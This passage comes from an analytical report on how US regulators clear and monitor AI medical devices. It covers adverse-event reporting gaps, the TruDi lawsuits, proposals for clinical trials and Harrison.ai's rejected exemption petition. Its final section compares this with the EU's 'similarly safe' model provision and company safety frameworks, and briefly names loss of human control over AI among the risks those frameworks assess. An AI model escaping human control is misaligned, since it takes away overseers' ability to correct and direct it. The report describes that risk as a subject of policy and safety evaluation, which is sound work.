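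Someone also has to notice the miss, and a cancer that both a radiologist and a program overlook may not be found for years. Useless software can go unreported too. Babic and colleagues give the example of doctors who find a triage program unhelpful and start to ignore it. They probably won't report a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the FDA hears about the problem.

The reports fit this explanation. Only two of the 943 carry ContaCT's product code, QAS, and none carry the codes for Transpara (QDQ) or for fracture software (QBS). The two products with the most reports give results that another test, such as a second blood glucose reading, can quickly show to be wrong. But programs that read scans may also have fewer faults or fewer users, and the reports aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

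### TruDi: from eight reports to at least 100

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to the system. By then, TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, the agency received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters. These reports are unconfirmed.

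The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allegedly happened after TruDi gave surgeons incorrect information about the position of their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and in another case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough had hers in May 2023. Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't verify these claims, and a court order restricts access to the supporting material.

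Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. It argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Both lawsuits were ongoing in February 2026.

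Integra is right that the reports can't establish a cause, but they also can't rule one out. According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the reported injuries involve a different function, the displayed position of the instruments. A software change could have affected both functions, and an investigator would need the system's records from the operations to find out. The two strokes are also hard to interpret because the same surgeon performed both operations. He was a paid consultant to Acclarent at the time.

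The rise in reports looks dramatic. Eight in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in roughly four years is 25 a year, more than nine times as many. But three things determine the number of reports:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems that someone reports

Reuters gives no sales or usage figures for TruDi, so the table below uses invented ones. It starts with 2,000 operations a year before the change, which would mean 8 reports in 6,000 operations over three years, or 1.3 per 1,000.

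| Operations a year after AI (invented) | Operations in four years | Reports per 1,000 operations | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 12.5 | 9.4 times as high |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 6.3 | 4.7 times as high |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 1.3 | Slightly lower |

Reports per operation rose sharply if use of TruDi stayed the same or doubled, but fell slightly if use grew tenfold. Use probably grew, because the product was new when the earlier period began and few hospitals would have owned it. Staff's willingness to report problems may also have changed. If surgeons performed three times as many operations with TruDi and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, the number of reports would rise ninefold without any change in safety.

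The share of reports that involved an injury hardly changed, from one in eight to about one in ten. This gives no sign that the typical problem became more serious, but the earlier period had only one injury, which is too few for a firm comparison. Even a true rise in the rate wouldn't prove that AI caused it, because surgeons may have begun to use the system for harder operations. Comparing similar operations with and without the AI features over the same period would be far more informative.

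### Attempts to collect better data

ECRI, a nonprofit patient-safety organisation, has run a confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it added a way to report errors involving AI. Doctors and hospitals can report a wrong output even if someone caught it before it reached a patient, so the network can record mistakes that wouldn't count as malfunctions under the FDA's rules. ECRI's experts assess every report and tell the sender what they found. By November the network had begun to receive reports about AI, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

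ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% weren't sure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small, and the tool respondents encountered most often was software that writes up consultation notes, so the results don't give an error rate for medical devices. But if a third of the people responsible for safety can't tell whether they have seen an AI error, a system that relies on people to report errors will miss many.

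Voluntary reports also don't show how many times a device was used, which is why the FDA is exploring ways to measure performance directly. On 30 September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to evaluate AI devices in real use and detect changes in their performance, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The American Hospital Association replied that the agency should concentrate on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of resources, as 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports. The concern about resources is reasonable, because a hospital can't calculate a program's accuracy until someone has established the correct diagnosis for each patient.

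FDA scientists are working on methods that might reduce this burden. The agency's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on detecting changes in a device's input data, monitoring its outputs and finding out why its performance changes. A hospital could check the inputs without waiting for diagnoses, and might quickly notice that a new scanner produces different images. It would still need diagnoses to find out whether the program had become less accurate. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, has a programme, PRECISE-AI, for monitoring and maintaining AI tools in clinical use, according to Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools*.

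ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA has also given it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that ECRI will recruit a group of US hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results in public dashboards and reports. If the hospitals record every use of a device, not just problems, the project could provide the problem rates that MAUDE can't. But hospitals that volunteer may be better than most at managing AI, so their results could be better than those elsewhere.

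## Should the clearance route for AI devices change?

The evidence supports keeping FDA review and requiring stronger studies of some types of AI device. It gives less support to requiring a large trial of every device, and least to letting companies skip review. The FDA and the device industry defend the present route as proportionate, while several researchers want more testing on patients. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a software company, asked that experienced companies be allowed to sell new radiology programs without a 510(k).

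### The case for keeping the route

Supporters of the present route argue that the evidence required should match the risk. Special controls already let the FDA require more evidence for a program that works alone than for one that assists a doctor. Makers of retinal software must therefore supply clinical data, while makers of stroke alerts can use stored scans. Supporters also note that the clinician sees the same image as the software and can overrule the software.

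One argument against adding more review is that delay can also harm patients. The FDA's device safety plan, which Kim quotes, counts "a patient's inability to access a potentially life-saving" treatment as a safety concern in itself. AdvaMed (2026), the device industry's trade association, argues that unnecessary reviews burden companies and the agency and keep products from patients. It was writing about low-risk laboratory tests, so its argument applies to an AI program only if that program is also low-risk.

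The FDA cleared Transpara in 2018, and the final results of the Swedish trial appeared in 2026. If the agency had required those results before clearance, American clinics would have waited about eight years for a program that helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers.

Delaying a device's clearance harms patients only if the device works, and nobody knows that in advance. Early mammography software reached clinics before anyone had tested it in ordinary practice, and it did not make radiologists more accurate.

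The clinician's check is also less reliable than it sounds, because clinicians can ignore the software's correct findings or trust its mistakes. That check therefore justifies requiring less evidence only if the manufacturer has tested how clinicians use the output.

Matching evidence to risk can also mean requiring more evidence. For instance, regulators could require more for breast cancer software than for wrist-fracture software, even though both are subject to the same special controls.

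### Proposals for more evidence

Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective testing before clearance or letting clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. The second option would let patients use a product early while giving its maker a reason to finish a study. Lee and colleagues don't say how long a clearance should last or what data would confirm it.

If clearances lapsed, the FDA would also have to decide whether later devices that had cited the lapsed ones as predicates could stay on sale. This would come up often, because AI devices tend to cite recently cleared predicates, and many devices would already have been cited by the time their clearances lapsed. The FDA would also have to withdraw products that hospitals had come to depend on, which is harder than refusing to clear them at the start.

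Ren and colleagues also use recall data to call for more rigorous clinical evaluation, but the link between missing studies and recalls may largely reflect faults in scanners. A better argument is that accuracy on stored scans does not show whether patients benefit.

Lunde and colleagues propose three stages:

| Stage | Study | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| Before clearance | Retrospective test on varied data, with patients' demographics reported | None given |
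| Around the time of clearance | Prospective study in normal clinical work, measuring safety and usability | 500 patients |
| After clearance | Trial at several centres, measuring patient outcomes and comparing subgroups | 2,000 patients |

The team told AuntMinnie that the most immediate change would be for the FDA to require advance registration of prospective trials for Class II and III AI devices. This could mean that companies must register any trial they run, which would take little effort and make unfavourable results harder to hide. It could also mean that every device needs a trial, which would demand far more of companies.

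### What would the studies cost in patients and time?

The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, according to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. If each needed both of the proposed patient studies, companies would have to enrol

255 × (500 + 2,000) = 637,500 patients

for a single year's radiology devices. The real number would be lower if updates to existing products could rely on earlier studies, and higher if some trials needed more than the minimum.

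Many would. The number of patients a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is and how much the software changes it. For a simple trial with two equal groups, a standard approximation is

patients per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who have the outcome without and with the software. A trial sized by this formula has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The first row below uses results from the Houston stroke trial, the middle row is invented, and the last row uses results from the Swedish screening trial.

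| Outcome | Difference to detect | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Living independently 90 days after a stroke | 32% against 42% | About 720 |
| Death among seriously ill patients | 10% against 8% | About 6,400 |
| Breast cancer appearing between screenings | 1.76 against 1.55 per 1,000 | About 1.2 million |

A fixed minimum of 2,000 is therefore more than enough for a large effect on a common outcome and far too small for breast screening. The minimum of 500 has the same problem. About a quarter of the participants with usable results in the IDx-DR study had the disease, so 500 similar patients would include about 120 cases. Among 500 women at a breast screening clinic, only three or four would have cancer, too few to measure sensitivity. Lunde and colleagues defend the figure partly on the grounds that most registered trials are smaller, but that doesn't show 500 is enough.

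The time needed also varies. Six hospitals each enrolling 20 patients a month would reach 500 patients in just over four months and 2,000 in about 17. A year of follow-up would bring the larger study to almost two and a half years, not counting preparation and analysis. By comparison, the median time for an ordinary 510(k) was 170.5 days among AI devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

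A hospital could get results much faster by running a program on 500 consecutive scans without showing clinicians the output, so no patient's care would be affected. That would be a useful check on accuracy in current patients, but it wouldn't show how clinicians respond to the output, which is why Lunde and colleagues want the study to take place in normal clinical work.

They acknowledge that a program may be obsolete by the time its trial ends, and the Swedish trial did test an older version of Transpara. A requirement for trials would need to specify how much a program can change before it needs a new trial.

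The FDA could limit these costs by setting requirements for each type of device, as it has for retinal software. Similar requirements for cancer-screening software would cover devices whose errors matter most and exempt software that only sharpens images.

### Should medical AI count as a device at all?

Kim argues that small reforms may not be enough because Congress designed the device rules for physical objects. An engineer can often predict from a catheter's width and shape how it will behave in a new part of the body. Nobody can make that kind of prediction by inspecting a neural network, and Kim compares these networks to drugs, whose effects doctors often learn only by testing them.

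If AI must remain under the device rules, Kim would change the law in two ways. A maker could cite a predicate only after showing that its own program performs at least as well on recent data not used to train it. This would supply the direct comparison that many applications lack, but a company may be unable to obtain a competitor's program. Kim's rule would also have prevented Transpara from using OsteoDetect as its predicate and probably sent it through De Novo.

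The second change would let the FDA refuse a device because of uses its maker doesn't claim. Kim's example is triage software, which only sends alerts but contains a model that can recognise disease. Doctors may start to treat an alert as a diagnosis. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to nearly all triage software, so the FDA would need a way to decide which products to refuse.

Kim's larger proposal is to regulate medical AI as a drug. This need not mean trials as large as those for drugs, because developers can test many programs on the same recent patient data and then have clinicians use them to some extent as a final step. Kim also cites a 2022 review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng in which 70 of 86 radiology programs did worse on data from outside the set used to develop them. That is good evidence for testing programs at other hospitals, but it doesn't show that every program needs a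 prospective trial, because tests on stored scans can reveal such a drop.

Kim objects to the idea partly because the FDA's drug centre would have to build AI expertise that its device centre already has. Kim also argues that ordinary software would stay with the device centre, so two centres might have to review the same product, and that each new version might need a fresh application like those drug companies file before human trials.

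Kim therefore prefers a new FDA centre for medical AI, which could also maintain shared test data that would let reviewers compare products directly. However, the agency would have to staff the centre soon after losing many of its employees.

### Harrison.ai's request for less review

Harrison.ai sells software that reads chest X-rays and brain CT scans, and it had eight FDA clearances when it filed its petition. In its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the company argues that repeated 510(k) applications cause delays and costs that keep Americans from getting products already available in Europe and Asia.

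The petition covered four legal types of software: triage (CADt), detection (CADe), diagnosis (CADx) and combined detection and diagnosis (CADe/x). As Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a company with one clearance for triage software could have sold other triage products without a 510(k). A company with a clearance for any of the other three types could have sold other products of all three types without a 510(k).

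Companies would still have had to meet the existing special controls, including tests of accuracy and readers' performance. They would also have had to monitor their products after sale, put the instructions inside the software and sell only to sites that trained their staff. Users would have had to be qualified to read the images without help. The main change would have been that no FDA reviewer checked the test results before the product went on sale.

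For example, under the petition, the maker of OsteoDetect, a wrist-fracture program, could have used that program's clearance to sell a breast cancer program without review. ScreenPoint at least had to show the FDA a study of mammograms.

According to Innolitics (2026), AZmed, Radiobotics and Quibim supported the claim about Europe by submitting comparisons showing that their American products have fewer functions than their European ones. These comparisons show that American rules or costs keep some functions off the market, but they don't show that the missing functions are accurate or help patients.

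The FDA had tried something similar in a pilot programme. It selected nine companies for qualities such as their safety record and offered their software a faster route, partly replacing review of the product with trust in the company. Kim reports that the agency conceded at the end of the pilot that it lacked the legal authority for such a route.

Harrison.ai relied on a different power. The FDA may exempt a Class II device if a 510(k) is not necessary to assure its safety and effectiveness, according to the agency's notice in the Federal Register (2025). The agency generally considers whether

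- the device lacks a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks
- the features that make it safe and effective are well established
- users could readily detect a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or the change would not materially increase the risk
- changes would be unlikely to move the device into another class.

If the FDA does not answer such a petition within 180 days, the exemption takes effect automatically.

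### What did radiologists and patient advocates say?

The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, reported its members' concerns and listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition. It did not ask the agency to refuse, so Innolitics overstates the college's position by counting it as an opponent.

One concern was that a company might get an easy clearance just to have it cover harder products. The college suggested requiring experience with the same kind of image and a related part of the body. Under that rule, a clearance for chest X-rays would not cover chest CT, but one for chest CT could cover abdominal CT. The college also did not want a clearance for a narrow program to cover a program built on a general-purpose model, unless the new program did a similar narrow task.

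Members also feared that the work of checking software would fall on hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it. Small practices would have to trust the manufacturer and would have less information, because exempt products would have no public 510(k) summary. The college therefore asked for public summaries of each product and compulsory participation in a national registry that compares performance across hospitals. It runs such a registry, so it has an interest in this recommendation, but independent monitoring would address a weakness in the FDA's adverse-event reports.

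One of the college's suggestions would weaken the evidence. It thought standalone accuracy tests might replace reader studies if only qualified readers could use the software, but qualified radiologists gained nothing from early mammography software.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. It argued that AI can fail without anyone noticing, by missing a finding or placing a patient too low in the queue, and that a company's success with mammograms is little evidence of how well its software for lung nodules works. It wanted the FDA to keep its review, make predetermined change control plans compulsory and let hospitals report changes in performance directly.

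The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, also objected in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), which addressed each of the FDA's criteria. The center argued that a clean history means little when reporting is poor and good studies after sale are rare, and that routine testing might reveal a fault only after it had harmed many patients. It wanted the FDA to limit any exemption to clearly low-risk tools and to require prospective evidence of patient benefit for software that influences important decisions.

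Of the 20 comments Innolitics classified, six supported the proposal, six opposed it and eight set conditions. Carey reports that most of the more than 45 comments opposed it. The 20 may not be typical, or Carey may have counted some conditional comments as opposition.

### Why did the FDA refuse?

The FDA rejected the petition in a letter on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the automatic deadline. It argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not allow it, according to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

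Carey argues that a past clearance does not show that the company is good at developing such software or will use the same methods next time. Carey adds that each new task may need different clinical experts, data and ways of establishing the correct answers. Testing whether software can find a lesion also differs from testing whether it can assess one a doctor has already found.

The agency supported this with a review of its records for every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software. It had put each of these applications on hold, partly because of problems with the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the companies already had an authorisation for similar software.

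This is good evidence that review makes a difference, because even experienced companies submitted tests that FDA reviewers found inadequate, and they had to resolve the problems before clearance. Under the petition's proposal, they could have sold those products without the agency raising the problems first.

However, the figure covers only one of many product codes, and a hold can result from an unclear description of a sound test as well as from a poor result. If every applicant fails to meet the agency's expectations at first, those expectations may also be unclear. In that case, better guidance could save time without removing the review.

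The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists can easily spot the software's errors. When a program marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, the radiologist often can't tell whether it is cancer without a biopsy, so an error may be discovered only after it has led to a wrong diagnosis. This is a strong reply to the petition, but it also weakens the defence of the present clearance route, which relies on radiologists to catch errors.

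The reasoning about past clearances also applies beyond the petition. If the clearance of a company's earlier program doesn't show that its next one works, the clearance of another company's program is even weaker evidence. A clearance is therefore only as informative as the tests of that particular device, and a chain of earlier clearances can't make up for poor tests.

The petition had one useful idea, compulsory monitoring after sale. The FDA objected that under the petition it would have had no way to assess each company's monitoring plan. But the agency could require monitoring and still keep the 510(k), since the law lists surveillance after sale among the possible special controls. In 2020 it declined to require monitoring for detection software, and it did not add that requirement when it refused the petition in 2026.

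### Does the FDA have enough reviewers?

Every proposal for more evidence would give FDA staff more to read, and the agency lost many employees in 2025. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that it still had more than 1,000 open jobs across the whole agency in November 2026, though the article is about drugs. Senior officials at the device centre say they are rebuilding its staff after the layoffs, according to RAPS's *Tarver*. The FDA asked for $7.2 billion for fiscal year 2027, an increase of 3.3%, according to Al-Faruque.

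The number of AI authorisations has not collapsed despite the losses. Innolitics counted 86 in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 91 a year earlier. These numbers can't show whether reviewers examined each application as closely as before.

Granting Harrison.ai's petition would have saved the FDA a limited amount of work. The company estimated that the affected product codes made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list. Applied to the 331 authorisations of 2025, that is about 50 reviews a year, and the actual saving would have been smaller because first-time applicants would still have needed a 510(k). The FDA would also have had to monitor the exempt products after sale. Kim, citing a GAO report, notes that the agency already reports having much less money for such surveillance than it needs.

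Clearer instructions could help both companies and reviewers. The FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency published the draft in January 2025. It also plans draft guidance on generative AI. Guidance might reduce the number of holds by explaining which tests reviewers expect, but it can't create the clearances that lapse, as Lee and colleagues propose, or change the legal standard of equivalence.

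## Where are general-purpose models judged by comparison with earlier ones?

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also used comparisons to decide how much testing or protection a model needs. Medical regulation relies less on comparison for this kind of AI. The FDA expects the predicate test (comparison with an earlier device) to suit generative AI, which produces new text or images, poorly. In 2026 it asked whether to assess such products more the way doctors are assessed.

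### Why the predicate test fits badly

To clear a device through 510(k), FDA reviewers need to know what it is for and how it differs from its predicate. Both are hard to establish for a product built on a general-purpose model. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing for the agency's outside advisers, gives the example of a program meant to summarise a patient's appointment. If the program invents a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned, it has functioned as a diagnostic device. The maker can name a single intended use on the label but also has to show that the product stays within it.

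A new device's technology can also rule out a 510(k) if it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness from the older product's. The FDA thought generative AI would likely do this when the older product has the same intended use but no generative AI. This obstacle is greatest for the first product of its kind, which could go through De Novo and become a predicate for later ones.

The model may also change after the comparison. Device makers usually build on another company's model and may know little about its training data or its next update, but the FDA holds them responsible for the finished product. An unchanged model can also give a different answer when a user rephrases a question, and nobody can test every possible question.

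### Two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. It isn't guidance and changes no policy, and the agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

The paper places each function of a product on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, from giving information, through telling someone what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the FDA's examples:

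| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a patient | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

A maker can't lower a product's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. The FDA is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would assess whole conversations, since a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the user what to do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure.

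The paper doesn't connect the axes to the existing system. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid doesn't show which products would fall into Class I, II or III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the axes should guide how much evidence a maker needs but not determine a product's class, predicate or route to market.

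That is a fair reading of current law, but it would also let a product high on both axes enter by comparison with an earlier device if its maker found a suitable one. The protection would then depend on whether FDA reviewers could ask for stronger evidence within the 510(k) process.

### An examination in place of a predicate

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluating generative AI devices before sale, modelled on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. The agency reasons that the devices' possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous for its usual testing, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Examiners of trainee doctors have the same difficulty, since they can't test a trainee on every possible patient.

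In the first stage, benchmarking, investigators run the product through large sets of test cases without involving patients. The FDA proposes ten elements to choose from according to the product's purpose and risk, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a question is rephrased. Investigators test the product as patients or clinicians would use it, because a supplier's scores for the underlying model don't show how the finished product behaves.

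Clinical confirmation follows, and could take any of five forms:

| Method | What investigators do | Does it affect patients' care? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the device on stored inputs from real patients | No |
| Shadow deployment | Run it during normal care but hide its output | No |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors use it | No |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its output on real cases | Not necessarily |
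| Prospective study | Enrol people and study the device in use, sometimes in a randomised trial | Usually |

The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case. Only such a study could show directly whether patients fare better with the device, so a generative product might reach the market without evidence on patient outcomes.

When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the performance of a median clinician. With either comparison, as in a reader study, a poor earlier device would not lower the standard. The choice between them matters because a product could match the median clinician and still do worse than the specialist it replaces.

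After an update, the maker could run the benchmarks again and compare the results with those from before sale. Like any comparison with a fixed baseline, this could miss the loss of improvements made after the baseline was set. The new model may also have been trained on the old test questions, a problem the FDA acknowledges with public benchmarks.

The FDA suggests a voluntary master file to help device makers learn about models they didn't build. A model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as where the training data came from, and device makers could refer to it with permission. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

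### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards?

The paper's most contested question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorised, strongly favours this. It argues that a pre-sale study examines one version of a product in one population, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

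Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. The FDA's guidance has allowed a similar exchange for some other devices, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. She also finds nothing in the paper on how a maker should set pass criteria for a product whose output varies. She thinks that question should come before the choice of tests.

One of the FDA's options for monitoring is to have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, which could catch missed diagnoses that adverse-event reports leave out. But patients would be using the device while investigators looked for its faults, so relying on this monitoring is easier to defend for advice about a rash than for advice about chest pain.

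*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The Chamber prefers tests of the specific tasks a device performs.

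### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

After the August paper appeared, a spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. However, according to the law firm Steptoe, UpDoc describes its diabetes app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models".

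The FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, through 510(k) on 23 December 2025. Patients report their blood glucose by voice or text, and the app gives them insulin instructions under a plan that their clinician has set. The predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, was the d-Nav System, which also calculates the next insulin dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The maker submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely.

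An earlier voice system for managing insulin went through a randomised trial at Stanford, which Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) describes as the clinical root of UpDoc. The FDA's decision summary mentions neither that trial nor a language model, although it names a "Conversation Service". It requires future changes under the device's predetermined change control plan to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

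Innolitics infers that a language model conducts the conversation while fixed rules calculate the dose. That could reconcile the two claims, because the FDA uses the term "GenAI-enabled device" only for products in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. But the conversation could still cause harm if, for example, the software records a glucose reading of 108 as 180 and the rules calculate a dose from the wrong number. The decision summary gives no error rate for recording readings.

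Makers of other dose calculators with a conversational front end can now use UpDoc as a predicate. A chain of clearances could therefore begin with a comparison whose public record contains no discussion of the language model.

Makers can also narrow a general model to one task. In September 2026, the FDA cleared software derived from a foundation model, a model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The software finds lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities on chest X-rays (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Its purpose resembles those of earlier detection programs, regardless of the underlying model. By contrast, Cognita's chest X-ray software drafts a report on the whole image. It has only a breakthrough designation, which does not permit its sale (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough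 Device Designation*).

### Products on sale without authorisation

Some generative devices are reaching patients through a pilot programme called TEMPO, under which the FDA can choose not to enforce the authorisation requirement while a participating company collects data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers a telephone therapy agent called Unpacked to Medicare patients with depression. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient and can take over treatment.

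Limbic has unusually direct evidence for such a product. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes a study in which investigators randomly assigned 227 volunteers to a session with a human therapist, a general-purpose model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. The average score was 4.5 with Limbic's software and 3.2 for the models alone, and Limbic's sessions scored higher than the human ones. The study covered single sessions and measured the quality of the conversation, so it doesn't show whether patients recovered.

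The investigators tested four underlying models. Quality varied when the models ran alone but was similar when they ran within Limbic's software. This suggests that a device maker can limit the effect of changing the model, although a future model version could still behave differently from all four.

General chatbots mostly fall outside device law. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA can infer that intention from the maker's claims and the product's design and distribution. Software for hospital administration or for a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease is generally exempt. Software that supports clinicians can also be exempt if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA does intend to regulate programs that give patients an individual diagnosis or treatment recommendation.

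The same model can be unregulated as a general assistant but need authorisation when it is part of a product sold for diagnosis. People still use general assistants for health. According to MedTech Dive, a researcher told an FDA committee that nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study had used one for mental health. General assistants do not have to be compared with an earlier device for these uses.

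### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU

Outside medicine, the closest counterpart to a predicate is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

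The Code calls the earlier model a "safe reference model". A model released since the Code appeared qualifies only if it has been through the full risk assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it. The company making the comparison must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. This favours a company's own earlier models, since rivals rarely share such details.

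The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm
- its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin
- no known difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

A device cleared through a 510(k) has to perform at least as well as its predicate, but the benchmark condition requires a new model to be no more capable than the earlier one, because greater ability could make it more dangerous. The provision therefore suits smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model better than a new flagship.

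A model that qualifies as similarly safe doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes one other exemption, for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer of a qualifying model also doesn't have to publish a summary of its model report, or of its safety framework if all its models qualify. The developer must still assess the model itself and report to the AI Office.

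Chains can apparently still form, because an exempt model goes through its developer's own assessment and so can complete the process and become the reference for another. Perhaps only the first model in such a chain would have had an external assessment. The benchmark rule limits drift, but the Code also lets developers disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. Several such gains could add up unless the developer also compares the latest model with the first.

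Outsiders may find it hard to learn how often developers rely on this provision, because developers who do so do not have to publish the summary that outsiders would check.

### Comparison in company safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks use both comparisons with earlier models and thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Companies revise them often, and the clauses below come from 2025 versions.

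Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of computing power that accounts for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in drawing out a model's capabilities.

The choice of reference model affects when a full assessment is required. Suppose three successive models each have twice the effective compute of the one before. None has four times the effective compute of its immediate predecessor, so a rule based on the previous release would never require a full assessment. Anthropic's rule would require one at the second doubling.

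Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It called for a new risk assessment when a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. This wording leaves more to the company's judgement than a fourfold rule does.

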